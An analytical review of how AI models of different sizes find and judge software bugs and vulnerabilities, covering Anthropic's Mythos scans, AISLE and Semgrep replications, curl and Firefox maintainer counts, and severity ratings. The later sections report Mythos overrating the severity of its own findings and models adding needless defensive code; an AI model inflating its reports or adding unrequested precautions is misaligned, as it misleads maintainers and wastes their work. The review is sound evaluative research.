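| The code alone | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| The lines that needed changing, all bugs in one run | 19.2% | 10.7% |
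| The lines that needed changing, one bug per run | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| The bug reports, all bugs in one run | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| The bug reports and the lines, one bug per run | 87.3% | 82.9% |

When Luna was given all the bug reports, it didn't have to notice any bugs itself, but it still fixed only half as many as Sol. When it was given one bug at a time and the lines to change, it fixed almost as many. Much of Sol's advantage in a long search must therefore come from keeping track of a lot of work at once. The third row comes closest to isolating recognition, because the models were told where each bug was but not what was wrong. Sol led by 8 points there, which is probably a real difference on 684 bugs but much smaller than the headline result suggests.

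The effort setting changed Luna's results more than the choice between Luna and Sol did. Luna fixed 0.5% of the bugs at its default setting, 1.4% at "high" and 2.5% at "extra high". Repeated runs also helped. On the five projects with the most bugs, one Luna run at "extra high" fixed 1.6%, and ten independent runs together fixed 4.1%. Across the whole benchmark, Luna cost an average of $2.24 per project at that setting and Sol $72.30, so ten Luna runs would cost less than a third as much as one Sol run.

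## Vulnerabilities found in real software, and attempts to find them again with small models

SWE-sweep and the other benchmarks use bugs that somebody has already found and fixed. An unknown flaw is a stricter test because no model can have memorised it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of such flaws in widely used software. Within days, other companies were trying to find the same flaws with small or cheap models.

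*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran the search. Claude first ranked each project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Each copy of Mythos then took a different file, with a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program". The copies could run the program to test suspected bugs, and a final copy filtered out reports that were wrong or trivial.

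Three of the flaws became well known:

- FreeBSD, an operating system, had a 17-year-old flaw in its file-sharing server. One function copied part of a network message into a fixed space without checking that it would fit.
- FFmpeg, a library for handling video, had a 16-year-old flaw. A table used the number 65,535 to mean "empty", but if a frame had enough slices, a real slice would get that number too.
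- OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw in the code that tracks which data has arrived. The code checked the end of a range but not its start. This was harmless except in combination with a second mistake, and with numbers so far apart that the program compared them wrongly.

The last two are edge cases because ordinary video and network traffic never reach them. Mythos can clearly detect subtle errors, but these findings don't show whether a smaller model would have found the same flaws.

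Everyone who tried to answer this question in April had a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic sells the model, and AISLE and Semgrep, which ran the best-known tests, sell security tools that customers have more reason to buy if a powerful model isn't enough by itself.

### Eight models and one function

AISLE published its first results within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the flawed FreeBSD function and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw in a single attempt. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, has 20 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token. Another of the eight, DeepSeek R1, is cheap but not small. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

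The prompt included the information that the function handled credentials from the network and that the length of one field came from the incoming message. The models only had to detect that the code didn't check this length against the space available.

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, even though the prompt told the models to consider how numbers wrap around when they get too large. Fort graded the answers from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, which has 120 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token, explained the whole flaw and proposed essentially the correct repair. Kimi K2 got an A− for a partial explanation. The other six got grades from B+ to F, and Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, described the OpenBSD code as robust.

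Fort concludes that detection ability is "jagged", meaning that it doesn't rise smoothly with size or price. The main support is a third test, in which Fort reports something close to inverse scaling. More than 25 models examined a short Java program that seems to pass a user's input to a database but discards it first. GPT-OSS-20b, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 correctly called the program safe, while many larger or more expensive models called it vulnerable.

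Within model families, however, the smaller models mostly did no better than the larger ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in all three of its runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. OpenAI's o3 was right in all three and o4-mini in one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both failed, while Opus 4.5 traced the data correctly but hedged its verdict. GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions all failed. The smaller model clearly did better only in the GPT-OSS family, where the 20-billion-parameter model was right and the 120-billion-parameter model was wrong. The evidence that size hurts is also weak because all of it concerns one program, which Fort thinks was almost certainly in the large models' training data, and some of the runs date from May 2025.

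### The repaired function

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and ran both versions through AISLE's models, three times each. The table leaves out Gemma 4 31B, which did not complete all its runs.

| Model | Flagged the flawed function | Flagged the repaired function |
|---|---|---|
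| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All six | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

A flag from these models therefore says very little. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

1.00 / 0.67 = 1.5

A flag multiplies the odds that a function is flawed by 1.5. If one function in 1,000 is flawed, a flag raises the chance of a flaw from 0.10% to about 0.15%. A programmer who checked all 1,000 functions this way would get about 667 flags, one of which would be right.

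Most of the false alarms came from the same mistaken claim, that a negative length could get past the new check. FreeBSD declares the length, in a different file, as a type that can't be negative. Even without that declaration, C would convert a negative length to a huge positive one, and the check would reject it.

GPT-OSS-120b was the only model that was right every time, but three runs are not enough to show that it is reliable. If each of the six models had a two-in-three chance of wrongly flagging the repaired function on each run, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one would pass all three runs. More runs would show how reliably GPT-OSS-120b handles this function, but not how it handles others.

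The prompt probably inflated both columns, since Fort acknowledges that it may have coaxed the models into looking for vulnerabilities.

AISLE's results include one pair of models from the same family, and the comparison mostly favours the larger one. GPT-OSS-120b recognised that the FreeBSD function had been repaired and explained the OpenBSD flaw, while GPT-OSS-20b flagged the repaired function every time and got a C on OpenBSD. Both found the original FreeBSD flaw, so a test without the repaired version would have rated them as equal on that task. The smaller model did better on the Java program. These results are too few to support a general conclusion about size, but they don't show that size is irrelevant.

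### How hindsight narrows a search

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (17 April 2026) reported a test that gave models less help. Semgrep asked five models to find the vulnerability, given either the whole file or only the flawed function, and ran each test eight times. The models were mostly flagships, so this was not a test of small models, and Mythos was not among them.

Semgrep's text and totals sometimes don't match its run-by-run results, so the table's counts come from the individual runs. A run counts if the model named the right function as its main finding and explained at least part of what was wrong.

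| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function alone | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Total | 2 of 40 | 25 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

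Reducing the file to one function raised the success rate from 3 runs in 80 to 56 in 80. The choice of model mattered too, but no model did well with whole files.

These results need some qualification. With the whole FreeBSD file, Opus named the right function in seven runs, but only after reporting something else. Gemini flagged the isolated FreeBSD function in all eight runs but didn't explain the mechanism. On OpenBSD, most of the successes were partial. Only four runs covered all three parts of the flaw, and in one of those DeepSeek then concluded that the code was safe.

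Semgrep did not test repaired versions, so it did not measure false alarms on them. Its prompt also implied that there was a flaw to find.

Failing in eight runs also doesn't prove that a model can't find a flaw. A model with a 5% chance of finding the flaw in each run will miss it in all eight about two times in three. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. It has not said how many times Mythos was run on the flawed file or how many of those runs succeeded. Opus might have found the flaw with the same number of attempts.

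Semgrep attributes AISLE's better results to hindsight. The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 source files, and the flawed one is 1,653 lines long. A tester who knows about the flaw can choose that file, cut out one function, and mention that the length comes from the network. Each step leaves fewer places where the model might search in vain or raise a false alarm. For OpenBSD, the hint about wraparound also revealed which kind of mistake to look for.

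Knowing the real flaw in advance also makes it easier to judge a model's output. If a model lists ten possible flaws and only the sixth is real, a tester who knows this can count the result as a success, but a maintainer has to investigate all ten.

Choosing the file is the least serious of these advantages, because Anthropic's search also gave each copy of Mythos one file to start from. A test on the right file can measure the hit rate fairly if the model would get the same prompt for every other file, but it doesn't count false alarms from the other 34,999 files.

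The same reasoning applies to cost. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would find it. Comparing the price of one small-model run on the right function with the price of Anthropic's whole search also relies on hindsight.

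An independent programmer ran a broader test the following month. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), from the blog *I've done some things*, used nine flaws that Mythos had found and that probably became public after the models' training data ended. Each model received the file but no description of the flaw. A small Gemma 4 model found four of the nine, as many as GPT-5.5. It had extra attempts because the software running it kept crashing, and the programmer suspects that other models would also have done better with more tries. With nine flaws and mostly one run each, four successes are compatible with a true hit rate from about 14% to 79%, so the test can't rank the models. It also can't compare them with Mythos, which would score nine out of nine because the test includes only flaws it had already found.

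### AISLE scans whole files

AISLE answered the objection about hand-picked code by building a simple scanner that treats every file in a project alike. Fort's *System Over Model* describes three stages. A model writes a briefing on the file, including where outside data enters it. In a second request, the model looks for flaws using that briefing and some worked examples. It then reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds, in which it can search the rest of the project for relevant code, and a final request determines which flaws to keep.

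Fort first ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD file, before and after the repair, using six models with three runs each. It found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the unrepaired file and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the repaired one. This gives a likelihood ratio of 13, compared with 1.5 in the earlier test. If one file in 1,000 contained such a flaw, a report would raise the probability that a given file was flawed from 0.1% to about 1.3%.

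A flaw reported by the scanner is more likely to be real than one reported in the earlier test, but part of this improvement comes from a stricter threshold. In the earlier test, the three models used in both tests caught the flaw in 9 of 9 runs and wrongly flagged the repaired function in 4 of 9. With the scanner, they caught the flaw in 6 of 9 runs and wrongly flagged the repaired function in 1 of 9. Hits and false alarms both fell, although the scanner also had the harder task of searching an entire file.

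The count of one false alarm also excludes any others in the repaired file, because Fort scored that file only by whether the scanner still reported the flaw that had been fixed.

To see how the scanner performs when the bugs aren't known in advance, Fort ran it over the entire FreeBSD kernel using GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. The scan covered about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines in ten hours. Hundreds of findings remained after the model reviewed them. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, the scanner produced less than one finding for every 35 files, which is far better than flagging two out of three repaired functions.

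With help from coding assistants, AISLE closely reviewed only the 30 to 40 findings with the highest confidence scores. Some were real. The maintainer of FreeBSD's file-sharing code confirmed one bug, and the FreeBSD security team began investigating a roughly 26-year-old memory error. But Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 were wrong, and most of the hundreds of findings received no close review, so neither the precision nor the false-alarm rate is known.

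The scan shows that a very small model can help find new flaws in heavily tested software without anyone pointing it to the right function. It's unclear how much of the detection the small model did itself, because Fort doesn't name the models behind the coding assistants. If they were large, the small model acted as a filter, selecting what they examined. AISLE's API bill for all these experiments was under $100, but that excludes the labor of the people who reviewed the findings.

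For another test, AISLE started with 15 vulnerabilities it had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort acknowledges that the scanner reliably detected only a handful of them, and that the one used in the comparison was chosen from that handful. Fort does not report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw Mythos had found.

Within each family, the larger models did better. Fort ran the models on three flaws: the FreeBSD one from Anthropic's announcement, the new memory error and the chosen OpenSSL one. GPT-5.4 succeeded in all nine of its runs, GPT-5.4 mini in six of nine and GPT-5.4 nano in five of nine. GPT-OSS-120b succeeded in nine of ten and GPT-OSS-20b in seven of nine. Three flaws are too few to estimate the size of the advantage, and nano's result may be inflated because nano had originally discovered the memory error. Still, the results fit a modest benefit from size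 better than no benefit.

### What the curl maintainers counted

Maintainers can judge false alarms better than the companies that send the reports. The most detailed counts come from curl, a program and library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) includes Daniel Stenberg's account of the project's first Mythos scan. Stenberg founded curl and still leads its development.

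| Date in 2026 | Source of the reports | Vulnerabilities reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Other verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos | 5 | 1 | 1 ordinary bug, 3 false positives |
| August | Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | 0 | – | – |
| Late August | AISLE | 29 | 6 by 2 September | not stated |
| November | Anthropic's OSS-Scanner | 45 | 5 | 36 ordinary bugs, 4 wrong |

In May, the Mythos report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but curl's security team agreed with only one. Three of the others were false positives, describing behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives.

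Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, since earlier AI tools had led to far more bug fixes. AISLE, Zeropath and Codex Security had prompted between 200 and 300 over the previous eight to ten months. But Stenberg also pointed out that there were many more easy bugs for those tools to find.

Curl still had flaws that Mythos had not found. AISLE (2026) reports that the project's next release, in June, came with 18 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), a record for curl. AISLE found six of them.

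The same thing happened in August. Stenberg wrote on 24 August that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), six had become CVEs by 2 September, all of low severity.

Fort argues that this is an unusually clean comparison, because Stenberg published the empty results before AISLE began and the maintainers decided which reports were valid. Both facts strengthen the comparison, but a security company has an incentive to publicise the projects where it beats a well-known model and leave out the others. Fort also doesn't say which models AISLE used, so either a small model or a large one in a better harness might have found the six flaws.

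By October, AISLE had 35 published CVEs in curl, more than any other group or person. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits a team of skilled people as well as the tool. Stenberg announced on daniel.haxx.se (2026) that the October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one that curl rated high. Two of the best-known scanners had found nothing seven weeks earlier.

The latest count is for OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects. On 5 November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl's maintainers confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were real bugs but not vulnerabilities, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. The maintainers had not yet analysed the 23 ordinary bugs when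 Stenberg wrote.

The precision is therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real problem counts. Both figures are correct, so someone could choose one to praise or dismiss the scanner. The 11% can't fairly be compared directly with the one in five from May, because the maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and some of the 36 might have met the earlier standard.

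By the looser measure, Anthropic's tools seem to have improved, from two real problems in five claimed vulnerabilities to 41 in 45. But five reports is a small sample, and Anthropic doesn't say which model OSS-Scanner uses. The change is consistent with Stenberg's wider experience of AI-assisted reports, which he describes in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) as typically accurate, though much too wordy.

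### What Mozilla found in Firefox

The Firefox results give a very different impression of Mythos. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150* (2026). In April, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 security bugs Mythos had identified.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes its better results mainly to much more capable models and to Mozilla's greatly improved way of using them, so the twelvefold increase can't be credited to the model alone. After Anthropic's first reports in February, Mozilla built its own harness and tried it with Opus 4.6, which found an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities. Mozilla then ran many copies in parallel. All this was already working when Mythos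 arrived.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its April releases. Besides the 271 from Mythos, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found another 111 itself. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos but were fixed in other releases, a third came from other models in the same harness, and a third came from older techniques such as feeding the browser random data. That makes roughly 308 bugs from Mythos and 37 from other models. Mozilla doesn't say how much searching each model did, so the eight-to-one ratio may mostly reflect how much Mozilla used Mythos.

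The Firefox work also shows how a harness can remove false alarms. Mozilla had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for flaws just by reading code, but this produced too many false positives to be practical. The newer harness makes the model write a test that demonstrates the problem, which filters out suspected flaws that can't be reproduced. Anthropic used a similar approach for the 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6 that it sent to Mozilla. A separate program called AddressSanitizer had already detected invalid use of memory in each case, and Mozilla confirmed all 112.

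With a check like that, a low false-alarm rate mostly reflects the check rather than the model's judgement. The check works well for memory errors, which a program can detect automatically. But the mistaken reports in curl's first Mythos scan concerned documented behaviour, and no crash could have shown whether the maintainers would consider that behaviour a flaw.

In November, OpenAI announced that a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found another 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

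### Successive models on one codebase

Opus, Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber each searched a different version of Firefox, with a different amount of effort, after the vulnerabilities found by earlier models had been fixed. Their counts of 22, 271 and 81 are therefore not comparable scores.

The order in which models scan a project can by itself reverse their ranking. Suppose a project contains 100 flaws, and each scan by a small model finds 30% of those that remain. Three scans find 30, 21 and about 15 flaws, leaving 34. If a large model then finds half of those, it finds 17. The large model is much better at detecting flaws, but the small model's first scan found nearly twice as many. In practice the large model would find even fewer, because the flaws left at the end tend to be the difficult ones.

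This could explain why Mythos found only one vulnerability in curl, so that result is poor evidence that Mythos is no better than earlier tools. Conversely, extra effort could explain much of the surge in vulnerabilities found in Firefox. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) makes the same point about software in general. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities published in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for companies and projects to search their code with Mythos, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding.

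If AISLE found a flaw in curl a week after Mythos scanned it, and the flaw was already present during the Mythos scan, then Mythos missed it in that scan. This doesn't show that Mythos couldn't find the flaw, since another run might have succeeded. A scan that finds no flaws is also poor evidence that the code is sound, as curl's next two releases showed.

Epoch AI concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos is at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget. It thinks the model's advantage probably lies more in producing fewer false positives and better judging which flaws matter. The evidence on false positives is weaker than this suggests, because it comes mostly from the impressions of companies and maintainers. None of these projects gave Mythos and a smaller model the same flaw-free code and counted the false alarms.

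One of Anthropic's own tests comes closest to a fair comparison of how many flaws each model can find. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos one run at each of about 7,000 places where outside data enters open-source programs, and recorded whether the model could make the program crash. No model had the advantage of going first, and a crash is hard to dispute. Sonnet and Opus each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, while Mythos caused 595.

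Opus, the higher tier, had no clear lead over Sonnet, but Mythos more than doubled the results of both. Size may be part of the reason, but Mythos is also newer and was trained differently. Anthropic's figures also don't show how many crashes Opus would have caused for the same money.

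## Whether an edge case is worth fixing

A crash proves that a flaw is real, but not that repairing it is a good use of anyone's time. A fix is worth making when the expected loss without it is greater than its cost:

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the edge case causes trouble over some period, L is the loss if it does, and C is the cost of writing, testing and maintaining the fix.

Suppose a fix takes three hours, and the edge case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing trouble each year. If the trouble is a failed report that takes 200 hours to sort out, the expected loss is 0.2 hours a year, and the programmer should leave the code alone. If the program instead silently corrupts customer records, and repairing them takes 10,000 hours, the expected loss is 10 hours a year and the fix is worth making.

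Both verdicts depend on guesses. Dividing the hours a fix takes by the hours lost in a failure gives the break-even probability, which is 1.5% for the report and 0.03% for the records. The first verdict would hold even if the probability were ten times higher. The second is less secure, because if the real chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be one hour and the programmer should leave that edge case unfixed too. The period also matters, because over 20 years the expected loss from the failed report is four hours, which might justify a three-hour fix.

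A model's comments rarely include the estimates behind its advice. One model might write that two requests arriving together could corrupt the records, and recommend a lock that makes the second request wait. Another might write that simultaneous requests are too unlikely to worry about. If the first assumed a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the second 1 in 10,000, both reasoned correctly and differ only in their estimates. A reader who sees neither estimate will probably prefer whichever comment sounds more experienced.

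### Why this is the hardest ability to score

A tester can check a bug by reproducing it, but can't check a probability of 1 in 1,000 that way. Suppose a model advises leaving 100 edge cases alone because each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing trouble in a given year. If the model is right, there is a 90% chance that none of them causes trouble in the first year. If the real probability is five times higher, that chance is still 61%, so a year without trouble is weak evidence that the advice was good. Fixing the edge cases removes even that evidence, because they then cause no trouble whether or not the fixes were needed.

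Because incidents are rare and happen late, testers usually look at what maintainers decided. Maintainers know their users and have to do the work of fixing the bug, but their records are hard to interpret. Patel and colleagues counted 1,988 bug tickets opened over five years for Django, a popular Python framework for building websites. Developers resolved 947 of them as fixed. Some of the other 1,041 may be duplicates or mistaken reports, and others may still be waiting for a volunteer, so an unfixed ticket isn't necessarily unimportant. A slow fix doesn't show that a bug is trivial either. The median fix took 5.3 days, but for the 22% of bugs that took more than a month, the median was 121 days.

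A decision not to fix something is better evidence, but reasonable people can decide either way. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that rejected an AI reviewer's suggestion to handle a missing value because they wanted the program to fail visibly at that point. Another team might prefer the program to keep running, and the code alone doesn't show which team is right.

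According to Anthropic (2026), outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings from its vulnerability searches that they had reviewed by 2 November, while maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported to them, or 12%. The first figure includes real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the affected code is normally unreachable, and the second leaves out important bugs that are still waiting for a patch. The share worth fixing could be almost anywhere in between. The figures also combine several Claude models, so they can't show whether a larger model is better at picking out bugs worth fixing.

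No published test appears to give the same edge cases to models of different sizes from the same family and score how well they weigh the likelihood of each case, the harm it would do and the work needed to fix it. The available studies each measure part of that judgement or something close to it.

### Whether developers accept the comments

The review comments that developers act on show some of their priorities. Cynthia and colleagues examined 54,713 comments that AI reviewers left on Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. These products come from different companies, so the study doesn't compare model sizes.

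Other rates vary widely. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko where developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments. Cynthia and colleagues cite earlier work in which 60% to 70% stayed unresolved. Alenezi also cites a figure of 7.5% from Google, but it isn't comparable with the other two because it is the share of all reviewers' comments that code authors addressed by applying an edit suggested by a model.

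Acceptance also depends on how easy a comment is to act on. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, the strongest predictor of resolution was whether the comment included a code change, and developers were less likely to act on long, complex comments. About a fifth of the resolved Copilot comments concerned documentation, whereas 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects. Copilot may have the highest rate partly because its requests are easier to satisfy. A model that raised only trivial points with one-click fixes could have a high acceptance rate while missing every important defect.

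Rejection is just as ambiguous. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment without closing the thread. In 67, the developer said the comment was wrong. The developer clearly accepted the point but decided against fixing it for now in only 44, either as an acceptable trade-off (19) or by postponing it (25). Most unresolved comments got no reply, so the reasons for ignoring them are unknown.

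Even a closed thread doesn't prove that anyone fixed the edge case. Alenezi gives the example of a function that should reject every quantity below one. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and the author adds a check that rejects negative numbers. The function now rejects −3, so the author can close the thread even though the function still accepts zero. Alenezi also tested a simple rule that treated a comment as resolved once the lines it referred to had changed. In artificial revision histories, the rule wrongly classed as resolved almost three quarters of the versions that still had the problem. Alenezi built those histories to test the rule, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens on GitHub.

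### Whether models and experts agree on severity

Severity ratings help quantify whether an edge case is worth fixing. In Anthropic's first report on Mythos, Carlini and colleagues had professional contractors review 198 of the model's vulnerability reports. The results were encouraging. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and a rating within one level in 98%.

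A larger sample showed less agreement on severity. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, confirmed that 90.6% were real vulnerabilities but that only 62.4% were high or critical. Mythos had therefore overrated the severity of about three in ten real vulnerabilities.

Maintainers disagreed with the model even more. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* describes 27 findings listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The table compares the model's ratings with independent scores and the maintainers' ratings.

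| Severity | Rated by Mythos | Rated by independent scorers and maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Mythos's severity rating matched the later rating in 13 of the 27 cases, was too high in 13 and too low in one. Someone who rated every flaw "high" without reading it would have matched 16. That comparison is a little unfair, because it takes hindsight to know that "high" would be the most common rating. The sample is also small. Even so, these ratings would have been a poor guide to which flaws to fix first.

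*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports on a larger set from September, in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data for prioritising vulnerabilities, and the security company Echo compiled Help Net Security's figures, so both companies have a commercial interest in showing that the model's own ratings aren't enough. Still, Anthropic's results from May point the same way. According to SecurityWeek, the security company XBOW also found that Mythos tends to overstate the practical relevance of its findings.

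Even if the early 89% is accurate for its sample, it may be weak evidence of agreement with maintainers. Anthropic's contractors may have worked largely from the model's reports, and if they saw its rating first, it could have influenced theirs. Maintainers also know how people use the software. Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for running automated workflows, as critical because an attacker could control other users' workflows. Temporal's maintainers rated it low because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential and could reach only workflows they knew about. Mythos rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO as critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium.

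Both cases depended on facts about access and deployment that are hard to learn from source code. A larger model might recognize that these facts were missing, but its size wouldn't help it find out how a particular company had set up its server. Maintainers can be wrong too, and they may have reasons to play down a flaw in their own work. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, Anthropic nevertheless defers to them in most disputes about severity.

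Even a perfect severity rating would not show whether to make a fix, because it doesn't include the cost of the fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines severity as the assessor's rating of impact, which corresponds roughly to L in the formula. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, objects that Anthropic publishes ratings without the scores behind them, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude exaggerated the damage or the ease of an attack.

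None of these figures compares models of different sizes. The closest is Fort's test, in which eight small or cheap models also rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos had found. Seven rated it critical, and Codestral rated it high, the severity listed on Anthropic's dashboard. GPT-OSS-20b and the larger GPT-OSS-120b gave it the same rating. But ratings of one serious flaw can't show whether a model distinguishes serious flaws from minor ones.

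### How severe the models' own errors are

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, does study severity and model size, but it measures the severity of the mistakes that models make. Wang asked 21 open-weight models 10,000 factual questions each and had other models score every answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). Borrowing a formula from the study of earthquakes, Wang then described how quickly errors become rarer as they get worse:

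log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, a reflects the total number of errors, and b is the rate of decline. A small b means severe errors are relatively common. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but b was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral. Each extra point of severity reduces the number of errors at least that severe to about 22% of its previous level for DeepSeek and 8% for Ministral.

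Larger models tended to have a smaller b. Among the dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the rank correlation between size and b was −0.56 when models scored the answers and −0.86 when people did. Taken at face value, a larger model's errors are more likely to be severe.

The finding is fragile, however. The human ratings cover only about 35 answers per model. For the ratings by models, Wang's method used a separate minimum severity for each model and ignored errors below it. With the same minimum for every model, the correlation changed sign, to about +0.8. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small slips but relatively more outright fabrications. But a direct measure of how many errors were severe had almost no correlation with b (0.13), so the claim about fabrications also needs better support.

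Making severe errors is also different from judging severity, so a model that invents a court ruling may still be good at deciding which bug to fix. Wang's check on the models that did the scoring is more relevant. When they scored an answer 2.0, meaning a moderate factual error, the score was too harsh in 33.5% of cases, compared with 13.7% for human raters. That resembles the overstatement in Mythos's ratings, although Wang doesn't break it down by the size of the scoring model.

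### Needless precautions

A model that overestimates risks may also write too much code to guard against them. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) uses a language model to label why a working patch is longer than the reference solution. One label, "overly defensive", covers code for edge cases that won't occur under the reference's assumptions. The labels describe patches, so they alone don't show whether larger models write more such code. They also rest on the assumption that the reference is the best solution. By that standard, a Pytest patch that handled conda environments would have looked overly defensive for 23 days, until users reported the failure.

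*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by including a fact that determines whether a precaution is needed. It has 200 programming tasks in two versions that differ only in that fact. For example, one version might show that requests always arrive one at a time, which makes a lock against simultaneous requests pointless, while the other removes or reverses that fact. GPT-5.6 Sol, also one of the models tested, judged whether each run had taken the precaution. It agreed with human judgements 96.5% of the time, and Luo and colleagues found negligible systematic bias in its verdicts.

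The study includes sibling models, each tested in its developer's own harness. A rough d′ comes from counting a precaution as a hit when nothing rules it out and as a false alarm when a fact does.

| Model | Took the precaution when nothing ruled it out | Took it when a fact ruled it out | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.7% | 58.7% | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.5% | 22.2% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 21.0% | 0.87 |
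| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42.7% | 18.2% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.0% | 19.2% | 0.64 |

Opus took needless precautions more than twice as often as Sonnet, but its d′ is about the same, so it seems to have a much lower threshold for taking precautions rather than a worse sense of when they are needless. Sol has the highest d′, but its lead over Luna is within the margin of error for 200 tasks. The d′ values are only approximate for this purpose, because a precaution that nothing rules out isn't necessarily worth taking.

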